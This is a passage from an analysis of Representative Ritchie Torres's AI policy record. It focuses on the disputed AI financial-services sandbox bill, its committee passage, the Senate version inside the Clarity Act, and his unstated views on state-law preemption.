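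Consumer Reports said that automatic approval "reverses the appropriate burden of proof", because regulators would have to find the danger before time ran out. That is true only when an agency fails to decide, since the burden stays on the firm in an ordinary review. But the bill provides no money for staff, and an agency with too few people and too many applications might often miss deadlines. An agency whose leaders favored light regulation could also let deadlines pass on purpose and never have to defend an approval.

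The wording of the tests also changed between the two versions. Consumer Reports pointed out that the 2024 bill required applicants to "demonstrate" benefits, while the 2025 bill asks them to "explain" them. The 2025 bill still requires the applicant to "show" that it meets the standards. A sensible agency would read this to mean that the explanation must probably be true, but a firm could argue that giving an explanation is enough. Consumer Reports credited the 2025 version with two improvements, the 120-day extension and the limit on repeat applications.

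Woodall and the National Association of Consumer Advocates both complain that a finance bill Torres co-leads would not require firms to disclose their use of AI to customers. The bill would let a bank test an AI product on customers without telling them, although in 2023 Torres wanted Congress to require labels on all generative AI output. Torres could reply that an agency is free to make disclosure a condition of approval, but that would leave the decision to each regulator.

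Consumer Reports proposed a narrower sandbox, limited to new uses of AI where the current rules are unclear. Firms that tried in good faith to comply would get legal protection in return for closer scrutiny, and no agency could waive the rules on discrimination, privacy, safety, fraud or deception. This would address most of the objections while still letting regulators learn most of what they might from a broader sandbox. It would not help firms that object to a clear rule because it is expensive to follow.

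### From committee to the Clarity Act

The bill was on the agenda of a committee hearing on 10 December 2025, according to a memo from House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025). The committee approved it on 13 May 2026 by 33 votes to 19. ACA International called this "strong bipartisan support", but the sandbox bill was more contentious than two other technology bills the committee passed that day, by 52 to 1 and 52 to 0. The press release gives only vote totals, but Torres presumably voted for his own bill.

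Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Statement on HFSC Passage of Disastrous AI Sandbox Legislation* (2026) called the bill "a giveaway to Big Tech and big banks". The committee's changes, which Woodall describes as "very modest", restored a role for the CFPB in overseeing banks' test projects and allowed agencies to write privacy rules "as appropriate". The House version also lets agencies order a project to stop without going to court, but only if it is causing "unmitigable or irreparable harm". Woodall says this would be too late for the customers already hurt.

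The committee sent the amended bill to the full House on 24 June, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026) records. Meanwhile, senators put a companion measure into the Clarity Act, a large cryptocurrency bill. According to Woodall, the Senate version leaves out the House's changes on privacy and stop orders. If the Senate's version of the sandbox became law, consumers would get less protection than the House committee had agreed to.

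The Senate failed to advance the Clarity Act on 15 September, with a handful of Republicans joining Democrats in opposition, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) gave the procedural vote as 49 to 50. In mid-November the bill's supporters were still trying to win over Democrats, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). The dispute is about cryptocurrency, so whether the sandbox passes the Senate may have little to do with its merits. Like the labelling bills, the sandbox and the Clarity Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

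### State AI laws and security letters

Torres's views on other questions of AI regulation are much harder to establish. The biggest of these questions is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans included a ten-year block on state AI laws in their budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, but a 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act has revived the dispute in a narrower form.

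We found no statement by Torres on preemption. House Democrats voted together against the 2025 budget bill, but it also cut taxes and Medicaid, so a Bronx Democrat had ample reason to oppose it whatever he thought about state AI laws. The finance bill doesn't show his view on preemption either. As introduced, it loosens federal rules and has no clause overriding state law, so a member could support it and still want New York to set its own AI rules.

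Members of Congress also wrote letters in 2026 about AI's security risks. Searches found no signature list with Torres's name and no public statement by him on AI from autumn 2026. This is weak evidence that he was silent, since members often sign letters that only the lead author's office publishes and make remarks in hearings that no reporter covers.
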